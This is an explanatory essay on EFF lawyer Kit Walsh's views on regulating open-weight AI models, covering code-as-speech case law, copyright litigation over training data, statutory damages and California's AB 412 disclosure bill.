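# Kit Walsh's defense of open AI models against over-broad regulation

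## Who Kit Walsh is and what is at stake for open models

Kit Walsh is a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US nonprofit that has worked on civil liberties in technology for more than thirty years. She directs its legal projects on AI and on access to knowledge. She thinks the law should address the particular harms AI does to people, but not through rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. This matters for open models, which anyone can download and run, because many of the people who build on them can't afford a legal department.

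Walsh came to AI through neuroscience and law. According to EFF's biographical page *Kit Walsh*, she earned a neuroscience degree at MIT, where she studied brain-computer interfaces and "designed cyborgs and artificial bacteria", then a law degree at Harvard. She litigated patent, trademark and copyright cases at a private firm and led the civil liberties and patent work of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic. In more than ten years at EFF, she has worked on free speech, net neutrality, copyright and what EFF calls coders' rights, the freedom of programmers and security researchers to examine, write and publish code without legal threats.

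Much of her work on algorithms has concerned criminal evidence. She described it in October 2022 on a panel of the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. A police laboratory swabs a weapon and finds DNA from several people mixed together. A vendor's program calculates how likely it is that the defendant touched the weapon. The defendant asks to see the code, and the vendor refuses because the code is a trade secret. Some courts at first accepted that answer. Walsh said 2021 was the year EFF and its allies turned the tide, persuading state and federal courts that the right to confront evidence includes a right to inspect the software behind it. (The published transcript, the Open Source Initiative's *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?*, often swaps her name with that of Kat Walsh, then general counsel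 of Creative Commons, so a reader has to go by the content. The litigator is Kit.)

Walsh pointed out that that DNA software involved no machine learning. Her category is algorithmic decision-making, which covers any software that makes or guides decisions about people. Her example on EFF's podcast in 2024 was a buggy Excel spreadsheet that a state used to decide who got health care. Someone who starts from cases like these asks what a tool does to the people it is used on before asking how powerful it is.

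Kit Walsh's remarks add up to roughly this position. Some uses of software on people, including predictive policing, are so harmful or unreliable that government should avoid them entirely. Other government uses need transparency and public participation before an agency adopts the tool. The state may regulate AI, but limits on spreading software or information have to survive First Amendment scrutiny. Copyright is a poor remedy for what generative AI does to artists. Regulation should not give incumbents control of the technology. At the end of the 2022 panel, she compared AI to the printing press, which many authorities responded to by restricting who could use one, and she urged vigilance against rules under which "only the already most powerful actors" benefit. She credited that last point to Kat Walsh, who had warned earlier about standards that only the largest corporations can meet.

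### What a download gives you

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer repeatedly feeds text through the model, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The final weights hold nearly everything that training put into the model, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it.

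The customer of a paid online service never gets that file. The customer sends requests to the company's computers and receives answers, and the company can log the requests, change the model overnight, refuse whole categories of work, raise the price or close the account. Someone who has the weights can run the model without an internet connection, keep confidential files in the building, retrain the model for a new language or task, examine its internals, and keep using the same version for years. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the professional uses. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) explains that some models need specialized hardware, while others fit on a personal device. Mozilla's *The State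 of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with the example of farmers in East Africa who already point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal.

The developer gives something up in exchange. It cannot recall a copy once people have it, and users can train away the safeguards.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, from China, is a current example. Open-source AI is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the code, enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and the freedom to use, study, change and share the result. Few developers go that far. When Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, none included the data recipe. But it can be done. A Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training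 code for Apertus, a model it trained on public supercomputers.

With weights alone, a researcher can test how a model behaves but cannot check what it learned from. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) argues for full open source for the benefit of science and society. Walsh touched on the same problem in 2022, when she wondered how many different artifacts of a system's development an outsider would need to explain its conclusions. An open-weight release meets that need better than a closed service does, but still falls well short.

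### Four months behind

Open models now trail the best closed ones by about four months on general measures. Mozilla takes that figure from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index. On September 1, 2026, the best open model was five points behind on that index, compared with an average gap of eight. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of tasks AI models can complete, is 4.4 months. By that estimate, closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can, but the open models' limit has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open models lag by four to seven months in hacking ability.

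Mozilla has an interest here, since it has championed open software for decades, but it also publishes results where open models lose. They lose clearly on expert professional work, where Anthropic's Fable 5 led Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. They also lose at finding several scattered facts in a very long text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%.

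A lag this short makes open models far more useful to independent developers than a lag of years would. It also means that once a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, can break into computer networks, a downloadable model may be able to do the same within months. Both facts shaped the political debate over open models in 2026. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) reports that on July 24 more than 25 American technology companies published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The same week, the White House accused a Chinese AI startup of stealing proprietary technology. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

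The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, so large companies as well as small developers support open weights. The small developers are numerous. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face now hosts more than two million models, though it cautions that publicly available models are not always meaningfully open. A duty that applies to "AI models" in general would affect many people besides the companies lawmakers have in mind.

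### Three kinds of license

People in this dispute use the word "license" for three different things, and they seldom stop to say which.

| Term | Who grants it | Who needs it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model license | The model's developer | Anyone using or modifying the model | Use of the released model on set terms |
| Training-data license | Copyright owners, usually for a fee | The developer | Training a model on their works |
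| Government license | A regulator | The developer | Training or releasing a model at all |

Walsh's own remarks on the subject in 2022 were mostly about the model license. She valued the certainty it gives, because people who follow its terms know that the licensor will not sue and can build on the work with confidence. She doubted its value as a means of control, because it cannot forbid fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and will not deter someone already set on breaking other laws. She added that parts of a machine-learning system may not be protected by copyright, in which case the license could not be enforced. Another panelist, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis of Hugging Face, was promoting "responsible AI" licenses that ban certain uses. Walsh thought licensing was worth doing, but nothing she said suggests that such terms could replace regulation.

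When EFF objects to licensing, it usually means licenses for training data, not government permits. Its 2025 comments on the White House's AI Action Plan opposed "AI licensing schemes", meaning systems in which developers must pay copyright owners before they train. EFF uses the term the same way in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Walsh's colleagues Corynne McSherry, Mitchell Stoltz and Victoria Noble filed in support of Anthropic against a group of music publishers. They warned that the publishers' "licensing model" would leave AI development to "the very few companies that can afford to make those deals".

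EFF's argument against making developers pay copyright owners doesn't automatically extend to government licenses, even though a permit costs money too. Copyright owners would set the price of a training-data license, and the requirement could apply to a student project as easily as to a frontier laboratory. A legislature, by contrast, can require a government license only above some threshold of computing power or capability. Whether a particular permit would price out open developers depends on where that threshold sits.

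### Kitopia

Walsh gave her fullest account of what she wants from AI in the 2024 podcast episode "AI in Kitopia". Kitopia is her name for an ideal world where everyone can understand the technology and use it to advance their own values, instead of values that a provider has hard-coded to extract something from them. It has an "intellectual commons" of research and development, and people have consented to the use of their data. She said she would like "a little AI muse that actually does embody my values", but that nothing like it existed yet.

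She did not mention open weights, but they fit her wish well. A person can give instructions to an online service, but the company still decides what the model will and won't do, and can change those rules later. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to suit themselves. The commons would require more than weights, because people also need the methods and data to build on research, which is closer to open-source AI.

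Walsh raised consent in connection with privacy. In the same conversation, she criticized the copyright suits over AI training, in particular the theory that an image generator trained on five billion pictures is a derivative work of every one of them. The two positions are compatible, since a person's privacy interest in a photograph differs from the photographer's copyright in it. But asking people's consent also costs money, which will burden a small developer more than Google, and Walsh did not say how her commons would cover that cost.

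Walsh also did not present better technology as enough. She said automation should mean less necessary labor and a higher standard of living, and that people would welcome it if the gains did not go to whoever owns the AI while displaced workers look for another way to pay the rent. In Kitopia, people have time to make art because their basic needs are met. An open model can give more people access to AI, but it does not by itself replace the income displaced workers lose.

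### What she has said, and what her colleagues have said

Her own record on AI policy is short, consisting mainly of the 2022 panel, an April 2023 article titled "How We Think About Copyright and AI Art", and the 2024 podcast. In August 2025 she co-signed a post on EFF's blog against President Trump's order on "woke AI", which requires companies with federal contracts to prove that their language models are free of "ideological biases". Walsh and her co-signers accept that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its views, but they object to its using that buying power to shape what everyone else can get. Walsh also told a reporter that the Action Plan's section on frontier AI and free speech seemed "motivated by a desire to control what information is available", a remark that survives in a repost titled *That is all*. The same plan contained a section encouraging open-source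 and open-weight AI, which the blog post does not discuss.

Her most recent Techdirt article, from January 2026, is about the video game *EverQuest*. The game's owner had used copyright claims against fans who ran modified versions on their own servers, and dozens of those servers shut down. The maintainers of the software that most fan servers rely on then accepted terms that let the owner withdraw permission "for any reason or no reason". The article is not about AI policy, but it makes the familiar complaint that people who build on someone else's technology depend on permission that the owner can revoke.

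EFF's 2026 statements on frontier models have come from people other than Walsh. Matthew Guariglia testified to Congress in June (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, urged legislators in September to base AI security rules on established best practices, and McKinney and Python (2026) returned to those practices in November in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*. An unsigned page on EFF's website comes closest to Walsh's own themes, and she may well agree with all of it. It calls for regulation that looks at "who uses AI, what products they use, and how they use them", and for enough room for new players to build something better.

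Walsh has made no known statement on whether developers should be free to release the weights of the most capable models, or on whether a regulator should license the companies that train them. Readers have to infer her answers from what she has said about software, speech and the printing press.

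## Why she would regulate harms and uses before models

Walsh's caution about regulating models comes mostly from free-speech law. On the 2022 Open Source Initiative panel, Luis Villa, a lawyer who has helped draft several open-source licenses, told her that software had gone essentially unregulated and that machine learning would end that period. He asked whether EFF's thinking was changing too. She disputed the history first. EFF, she said, deals all the time with people who cannot publish their software because of export controls or the US law against breaking digital locks. She also said lawmakers tend to regulate new technology too early, when they can see some harms, and shut off good software in the process. Then she gave her view of the law. Together with her remarks on police tools, it makes an argument in four steps:

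1. The First Amendment protects software and the tools people use to create new expression.
2. That protection is a balancing test, so the government can still regulate.
3. Before the government bans the spread of code, it has to look for less restrictive means.
4. A rule on a specific use is often such a means, because it targets the harm and leaves everyone else free to share the software.

Walsh "wouldn't say that First Amendment is a ban on regulating artificial intelligence tools", and she named privacy as an equally fundamental right that can outweigh some sharing of information. She did not explicitly say that regulation should focus on specific uses, but this can be inferred from how she treats particular government tools.

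Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023), by Zuzanna Warso, makes a European legal argument for regulating misuse before models. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression, and any limit on it has to be proportionate to its goal. Warso therefore wants legislators to prevent actual misuse and not restrict the sharing of models. She compares an open model to a book on setting up a life-sciences laboratory, which should not be banned just because a reader could use it to make something dangerous. Her conclusion depends on how large the danger is. In 2023 she placed fears of existential risk "in the realm of the imaginary", but new evidence could change the result of a proportionality test.

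### The Snuffle case

The idea that code is speech goes back to *Bernstein v. United States*, in which EFF represented Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley doctoral student. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts the history in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Bernstein had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules covered encryption in the 1990s, so he needed the State Department's permission to share it. The department refused permission for both the source code and his academic paper about it. He sued and won. The district court compared source code, which people write and read, to mathematical and musical notation. It also extended protection to object code, the ones and zeros that the computer runs.

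The Ninth Circuit upheld his victory in 1999 on narrower grounds. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs. It took no position on object code because it had no evidence that anyone used it expressively. A dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool". The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, which left the appeals ruling that made the doctrine famous without legal force. The government settled before the rehearing.

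Other courts took up the reasoning anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether the export rules could stand. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program made a computer do.

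The newest appeals ruling makes even the first part harder to win. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit about a state law against giving unlicensed people the files for 3D-printing a gun. She held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code", and that anyone who invokes the amendment must show that the code expresses something in the use at issue. Judges should consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what, if anything, the code communicates. She did not decide whether the gun files are speech, because the plaintiffs had not explained them well enough.

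Defense Distributed (2026), the company that publishes the files, has asked the Supreme Court whether code needs such "additional indicia of expressiveness". In September the Court told New Jersey to respond, which does not mean it will take the case (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). If other courts follow Krause, an open developer will have to prove that a release is expressive before the government has to justify restricting it.

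### Nobody reads the weights

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. Rozenshtein points out that someone with basic Python can understand a short program that trains a toy model, while even a skilled engineer sees the resulting weights only as a list of numbers, which in a real model runs to billions. He concludes that weights mainly instruct a machine, and that they don't count as speech just because a researcher can learn something from them. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that a new padlock isn't speech even though handing it to someone is the best way to explain how it works.

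Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* stresses that people don't write weights either. Leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. The article defended S.B. 1047, a California bill that would have restricted the release of some frontier models unless the developer could reasonably exclude certain extreme dangers. The governor later vetoed the bill.

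Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment*, make the best direct case for treating weights as protected speech. Writing for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, they draw on the district court's ruling in *Bernstein*, which compared object code to the paper roll in a player piano. The roll only directs the instrument, but the law still protects the music on it. They argue that weights likewise communicate with a computer, and that speech can be entirely functional, as recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are.

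This argument has poor support in later cases. The Ninth Circuit did not adopt the ruling on object code. The Second Circuit said in *Corley* that communication solely with a computer is never protected. Krause rejected a similar comparison between code and a musical score, because people always play music expressively but often run code for no expressive reason. The comparison to a recipe is also weak, because a cook can read a recipe.

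Walsh's own wording suggests a better argument. In 2022 she wanted First Amendment scrutiny for rules on both information and "tools for creating new artistic expression." On that view, a ban on model weights limits what people can write, draw and program, even if the weights themselves express nothing. The law professor Peter Salib denies that a model's output is protected speech, but accepts that the First Amendment applies, less stringently, when the government regulates tools that help people speak, such as loudspeakers. Rozenshtein also concedes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game just because its object code isn't speech.

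He replies that most people use models through online services and so don't need the weights. He is right about most users, but a writer needs the weights if the service refuses to discuss her subject, and so does a lawyer who can't send a client's papers to another company. A judge might still decide that online access is good enough for the public as a whole.

Judges have only begun to consider whether the First Amendment protects what a model produces. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes one of the first to do so, who faulted the defendants for not explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom warns that without protection for outputs, the government could dictate what models say. The free-speech case is strongest against this kind of control. Chilson and Whitehair want strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, for any law that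 requires a model to answer in ways the government prefers. Even the scholars defending S.B. 1047 agree that courts should strike down a law banning AI from criticizing the government.

Courts would probably apply an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, to a safety rule on weights. The government would need a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule could not burden speech more than that interest required. But the Lawfare scholars note that the Supreme Court does not insist on the least restrictive means. Walsh's demand that the government look for milder measures is good advice to a legislature, but a court would not necessarily strike down a law that restricted only the most dangerous models after lawmakers had considered rules on use and found them inadequate.

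EFF has since applied the encryption argument to frontier models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not easily tell who was a foreign national. Tori Noble and Corynne McSherry responded on EFF's blog that "code is still speech" and that freedom of expression requires access to such tools. They also accepted that cybersecurity risks "may ultimately justify limited regulations". Walsh did not sign the post, but it strikes much the same balance as her 2022 answer.

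Anthropic had not released the weights of either model, so the dispute was about access to a service. Open developers may have more protection under the export rules themselves, which exempt software that has already spread widely. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, that exemption reflects First Amendment values.

### Where she wants firmer rules

Walsh is much less cautious about regulation when the government uses software on people. Her clearest example is predictive policing, in which a program studies past records and suggests where officers should patrol or whom they should investigate. She argues that the records show what the police did, not who committed crimes. On EFF's podcast, she said that people who got away with something don't fill out surveys about it, and that a program that could really predict crime would send officers to Wall Street. The software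 is built to reproduce past policing as if it were the ideal. On the same podcast, Cindy Cohn, then EFF's executive director, cited research by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which found that such systems increase the bias in their data.

Walsh makes the same objection to software that helps decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. She argues that a more powerful model would not help, because the information it needs does not exist. She overstates this a little, since victims report many burglaries and car thefts, and those reports depend less on where officers patrol. But the police still decide what to record and whom to arrest, and a program that predicts which people are dangerous has little other data to use.

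Walsh calls police facial recognition "just harmful". She did not base that judgment on error rates, so a more accurate system might not satisfy her. She also objects to how developers get the training pictures. In the 2000s she put photographs of her face on Flickr, never imagining that they might be used to train a system that police would use to imprison people. The Creative Commons license she chose let others copy the pictures, but it did not waive her privacy rights.

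She doesn't think having a person make the final decision is enough. Some officials will follow an AI's recommendation because it gives them cover for a biased choice, and others because they come to trust the machine. Labor lawyers have told EFF that discrimination is harder to prove when an employer can point to an algorithm.

Public benefits raise a different problem because agencies make policy there without appearing to. They often buy decision software through procurement, as they would a printer, but a program that decides who gets care is in effect a regulation. If the legislature changes the law and nobody updates the program, officials go on applying the old law. The faulty health-care spreadsheet left out important factors, and some of the people challenging it died before their lawyers could help them. Walsh wants agencies to disclose such tools and hear from the public before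 adopting them, as they would with a new regulation.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that states may violate the First Amendment when they force AI companies to publish information. Walsh's proposal for government tools is less likely to raise this problem, because an agency can disclose its own rules and refuse to buy from a vendor that won't open its code.

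Disclosure of the code for DNA software used by New York City's chief medical examiner's office revealed a hidden function that, in Walsh's words, "might be sending people to jail improperly". Once such a flaw is on the record, she explained, a court can disqualify the program, and defendants elsewhere can cite it when they ask to inspect other software. It also gives the public a reason to demand scrutiny before another agency buys a similar tool. The defense lawyers did not need a new AI law to get the code, but a defendant can demand it only after being charged, so Walsh has good reason to want review before adoption as well.

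Walsh would not rely on voluntary disclosure. Model cards, short documents by developers describing a model's strengths and limits, are useful when the developer wants to be honest. But she said that even a law requiring them would be inadequate by itself, because some vendors profit from preventing scrutiny.

### Inputs, creation and use

Near the end of that discussion, Walsh listed three points where the law can intervene: a technology's inputs, its creation, and its use. She called them all "valid". Her complaint about the Flickr photographs is an argument for a rule on inputs, and a ban on predictive policing is a rule on use. She did not say what a good rule on creation would look like, but she did not exclude one, so her position is less absolute than "regulate only uses".

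Kat Walsh of Creative Commons was skeptical of rules on how a system works, because they block good uses and invite companies to find ways around them. She wanted regulators to look at what people do with a system. Villa objected that some processes cannot be judged by their outcomes alone, and gave the example of a case for which he had recently been called for jury duty. Jury selection took two weeks, and the court spent much of that time asking potential jurors about their biases, including their views on police, drugs and race, because nobody can second-guess the verdict afterwards.

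He was right, and Kit Walsh's DNA cases support his point even better than his jury example does. Nobody has an independent record of who touched the gun, so someone has to examine the program to tell whether its probability is wrong. Pretrial detention has a similar problem, since a judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back for trial. In cases like these, a rule on use has to require steps such as inspection and testing.

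But jury selection examines people for one particular trial, without requiring citizens to get approval before they form opinions. A court can likewise insist on seeing the code behind a piece of evidence without giving a regulator control over which models anyone may publish. Villa's objection justifies close inspection of software that helps decide whether someone goes to jail. A government license to release a model would need some other justification, such as harms too severe to address only after they occur.

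## How copyright liability and paperwork would burden open developers

A law can stop people from sharing open models without banning the practice if they can't afford to comply. Suppose a new rule costs every developer $50,000 a year in legal fees and record-keeping. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend only 0.0005% of it on compliance. A volunteer who gives her model away has no revenue to cover the cost, so she would stop sharing it, and the company would have less competition.

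At the Open Source Initiative's 2022 panel, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis roughly estimated that meeting the EU's rules for high-risk AI, then still in draft, could cost from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. He compared certification to a patent, because a company that has paid for one wants a return on the money. The argument works only if the rule applies to small developers and the cost is mostly fixed, because a volunteer with no revenue would pay nothing if the fee were a share of revenue.

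Walsh made the same point by comparison with the printing press. She traced copyright to the authorities' attempts to control who could print, and mentioned 15th-century Venice and the Statute of Anne, Britain's copyright law of 1710. Venice is a good example, since in 1469 it gave one printer a five-year monopoly on printing in the city. The Statute of Anne fits less well because Parliament had already let press licensing lapse, and the statute gave authors a right that London's book-trade guild had reserved for its own members. The history supports her warning about gatekeepers better than it supports a general suspicion of copyright.

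### The way someone draws eyes

In 2023 three artists sued the companies behind several image generators, including Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. They argued that Stable Diffusion itself was an infringing derivative work of every image in its training data. A derivative work is a new work based on an older one, such as a film of a novel, and normally requires the copyright owner's permission.

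Walsh answered them that April in her article for EFF. A derivative work infringes only if it is "substantially similar" to the original, and a model is a file of numbers that doesn't resemble a painting. The Stable Diffusion model held about four gigabytes drawn from more than five billion images, or less than one byte per image. Even a tiny image file takes thousands of bytes, so the model could not be storing them all. Much of what it did store belongs to nobody, such as the fact that cats have four legs or the convention that wavy lines mean shaking. Even if a court called the model a derivative work, she thought fair use would probably protect it, as it protects search engines that copy pages to index them.

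Walsh worried more about the theory's effect on artists. Without the similarity requirement, an illustrator who copied the way a favorite artist draws eyes could be liable even if the finished picture looked nothing like that artist's work.

The byte count is only an average, though, so a model could keep almost nothing of most pictures and nearly all of a few. Walsh cited research that put the chance of reproducing a given training image below one in a million, but acknowledged that the risk was higher for images that appeared many times in the data. She wrote that the strongest lawsuit would come from someone whose picture the model had reproduced.

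### What judges have decided so far

In 2023, Judge William Orrick rejected the artists' broadest claim about outputs. He found it "simply not plausible" that every training image was under copyright or that every output relied on copyrighted ones, according to Techdirt's *The AI Copyright Hype* (2024). He let the artists revise their claims, according to Fenwick's *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*.

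That ruling left open the theory Walsh had attacked, which concerned the model itself. In August 2024 Orrick let the artists proceed on claims that the model contains their works in some form, and that distributing the model therefore distributes the works. Whether the model does contain them depends on the evidence, and Orrick has since moved the hearing on that question to September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

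The distribution claim is a bigger threat to open developers than to companies that sell access online, because an open developer distributes a copy of the weights with every download. If the weights count as a copy of someone's pictures, the sites that host the weights could be liable too. A newer suit over about 104,000 car photographs already names Hugging Face as a defendant, along with Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Copyright owners have a practical reason to sue hosts, since nobody can easily police what millions of people do with models on their own machines, as Moody (2026) points out in *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder*.

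Fair use could still defeat such claims. In June 2026 the staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) knew of only three trial-court rulings on whether training on copyrighted works is fair use:

- In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the judge held that training the Claude models on books was fair use. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the authors had brought no meaningful evidence that AI-written books would damage the market for theirs. With better evidence, he wrote, authors would "often win".
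- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), the court ruled against a startup that had used material from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. Ross appealed, and the Third Circuit had heard argument by June 2026.

The first two judges disagreed about competition. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains that the *Bartz* judge did not count competition from new, non-infringing AI text as a harm. Judges in later cases are not simply following *Bartz* either. In late October 2026, the judge in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Walsh's 2023 prediction about fair use has held up reasonably well, but an appeals court could still rule the other way.

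Chhabria suggested that training for nonprofit purposes such as medical research might be fair use even if it somewhat harmed the market. That reasoning could help a university, but it is less clear whether it would help a volunteer whose free model anyone can use commercially.

Ross is the best example of what a small company risks. It asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused and later sued. The lawsuit left Ross without enough money to operate, and it shut down in January 2021, four years before a court rejected its fair use defense.

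### Ten thousand works

On the podcast, EFF's *How to Fix the Internet*, Walsh called copyright penalties "essentially a financial death sentence for the typical person in the United States". She was talking about statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim without proving any loss. Under 17 U.S.C. § 504(c), the ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and the court picks the amount. For 10,000 eligible works:

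- Minimum: 10,000 × $750 = $7.5 million
- Maximum: 10,000 × $30,000 = $300 million

If the infringement was willful, the maximum rises to $150,000 per work, or $1.5 billion in this example.

A work is eligible for statutory damages only if its owner registered it with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began, or within three months of first publishing it. Many pictures online don't meet this requirement, so a developer might have to copy far more than 10,000 images to reach these figures. Damages are set per work, so a thousand downloads of the same model would not multiply the total. The court must cancel statutory damages for nonprofit schools and libraries that reasonably believed their copying was fair use, but volunteers and small companies don't get this protection.

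To settle with the authors in *Bartz*, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for nearly 500,000 books, or about $3,000 each, which is four times the ordinary minimum. The court delayed approval in May 2026, partly over the lawyers' fees. The $3,000 is not a market price for training data, because the settlement was for pirated copies and a 2025 ruling had found the training to be fair use. But at the same rate, 10,000 works would cost $30 million, a fiftieth of Anthropic's settlement and still more than most small developers could afford.

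Few hobbyists are likely to face such a bill, because copyright owners generally sue defendants who can pay. Hobbyists are more likely to suffer indirectly, if a hosting site removes models or a large company stops releasing the weights they build on.

### Paying to train

Developers could avoid this risk by licensing everything they train on. EFF argued in a summary of its 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan that requiring this would limit AI development "to the highest bidders" and protect large technology and media companies, while doing little for the artists it is supposed to help. It compared the idea to giving a bullied child more lunch money to hand to the bully. Walsh had made a similar point in 2023, when she warned against leaving image generators in the hands of companies that already squeeze creators. In its 2025 comments, EFF also asked the government to favor open-source tools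 in its own purchases.

The court records support EFF's claim that licenses are hard to get. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, tried to license books, found it harder than expected, and then took them from pirate libraries. Ross couldn't buy a license from the one company it needed. A volunteer would have even less chance than Meta of negotiating with hundreds of publishers.

But Meta also benefits greatly from free training data. Chhabria found it hard to believe that fair use would let a company make "billions or trillions of dollars" from a tool that floods the market for the books it was trained on. Congress could set a royalty as a share of revenue, so that Meta would owe a lot while a developer who earns nothing from a free model would owe nothing. EFF's objection is much stronger against licenses that every developer has to negotiate itself.

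### One developer under A.B. 412

California's A.B. 412 would have required disclosure but not payment. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the bill to let copyright owners find out whether a developer had trained on their work. EFF opposed it from the start. Mullin (2025) warned in *California’s A.B. 412* that it could crush startups and "cement" a monopoly for the largest companies.

A woman in Fresno might download an open-weight image model, retrain it on 5,000 botanical drawings she found online, and post the new weights for free. Under the May 28, 2026 version of AB 412, she would have been a "developer" if her retraining counted as a substantial modification, because she made the model available to Californians. According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), she would have had to list every registered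 work she knew was in the training data and make reasonable efforts to identify the rest, along with their owners.

Rindala Alajaji called this "effectively impossible" in the letter she signed for EFF (2026) on June 1. She wrote that nobody can run a mass automated search of the Copyright Office's records, and that an owner may register a work after the developer has looked. She also objected that the burden would fall on "independent developers tweaking existing models". Alajaji was right about that version, because our Fresno developer could hardly have identified the owners of 5,000 drawings, let alone the owners of the images used to train the original model, which she had never seen.

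Legislators then removed most of that problem. Under the last text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), copyright owners first had to prove their identity and supply registration numbers. The developer then had 30 days to search the datasets and records she kept and reply with a list of matches. She would presumably have had to search only her own 5,000 drawings, since she had no records of the original training. She also needed a request form on her website and had to keep the requests for as long as the model was available plus five years.

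The penalty was $1,000 per violation, and each day of delay was a new violation, so a reply 60 days late could cost $60,000. But the copyright owner had to give 30 days' notice before suing, and the developer could cure the violation by answering within that time.

The exemptions would have done little for her:

| Exempt model | Would it cover her? |
|---|---|
| Trained only on datasets that are public and free | Only if the original model's data were public too |
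| Developed and used solely by universities or government for noncommercial research | No |
| Trained only on works the developer owns or has licensed | No |
| Trained on no registered works | Possibly, but she has no way to know |

The first exemption favored open-source AI over models that are only open-weight. She might have qualified if she had started from a model like Apertus and published her drawings as a dataset, though she might not have had the right to publish them. EFF overlooked this exemption when it wrote in its letter that the bill made no exception for open-source experimentation. The university exemption was narrower than it sounds, because a university would probably have lost it by posting its weights for businesses to use.

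The last text also covered only models in commercial use or made available for "reasonably foreseeable commercial use". A developer could have tried to avoid coverage by banning commercial use in her license, but then her model would no longer have been open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

She would still have needed a way to recognize cropped or resized pictures, and perhaps an hour with a lawyer. The Transparency Coalition, which backed the bill, told senators that software had been matching such images for 30 years. She could probably manage this nuisance with 5,000 drawings, but a popular model could attract requests from many owners, each entitled to ask once a quarter. Mullin (2026), in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible*, argued that the bill would lock in the largest companies' power. His post appeared the day before the main amendment,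 and his argument is much weaker against the final text. Trade groups for large technology companies also opposed the bill, which they might not have done if they had expected to profit from it.

The bill never became law. It passed the Assembly 45 to 16 in May 2025 and cleared two Senate committees in June 2026, the second by 12 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) held it in committee on August 13. California's legislative session has ended, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so the bill's supporters would need to introduce a new one. An earlier California law still requires developers, including those who charge nothing, to post a general summary of their training data.

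### What the artists need

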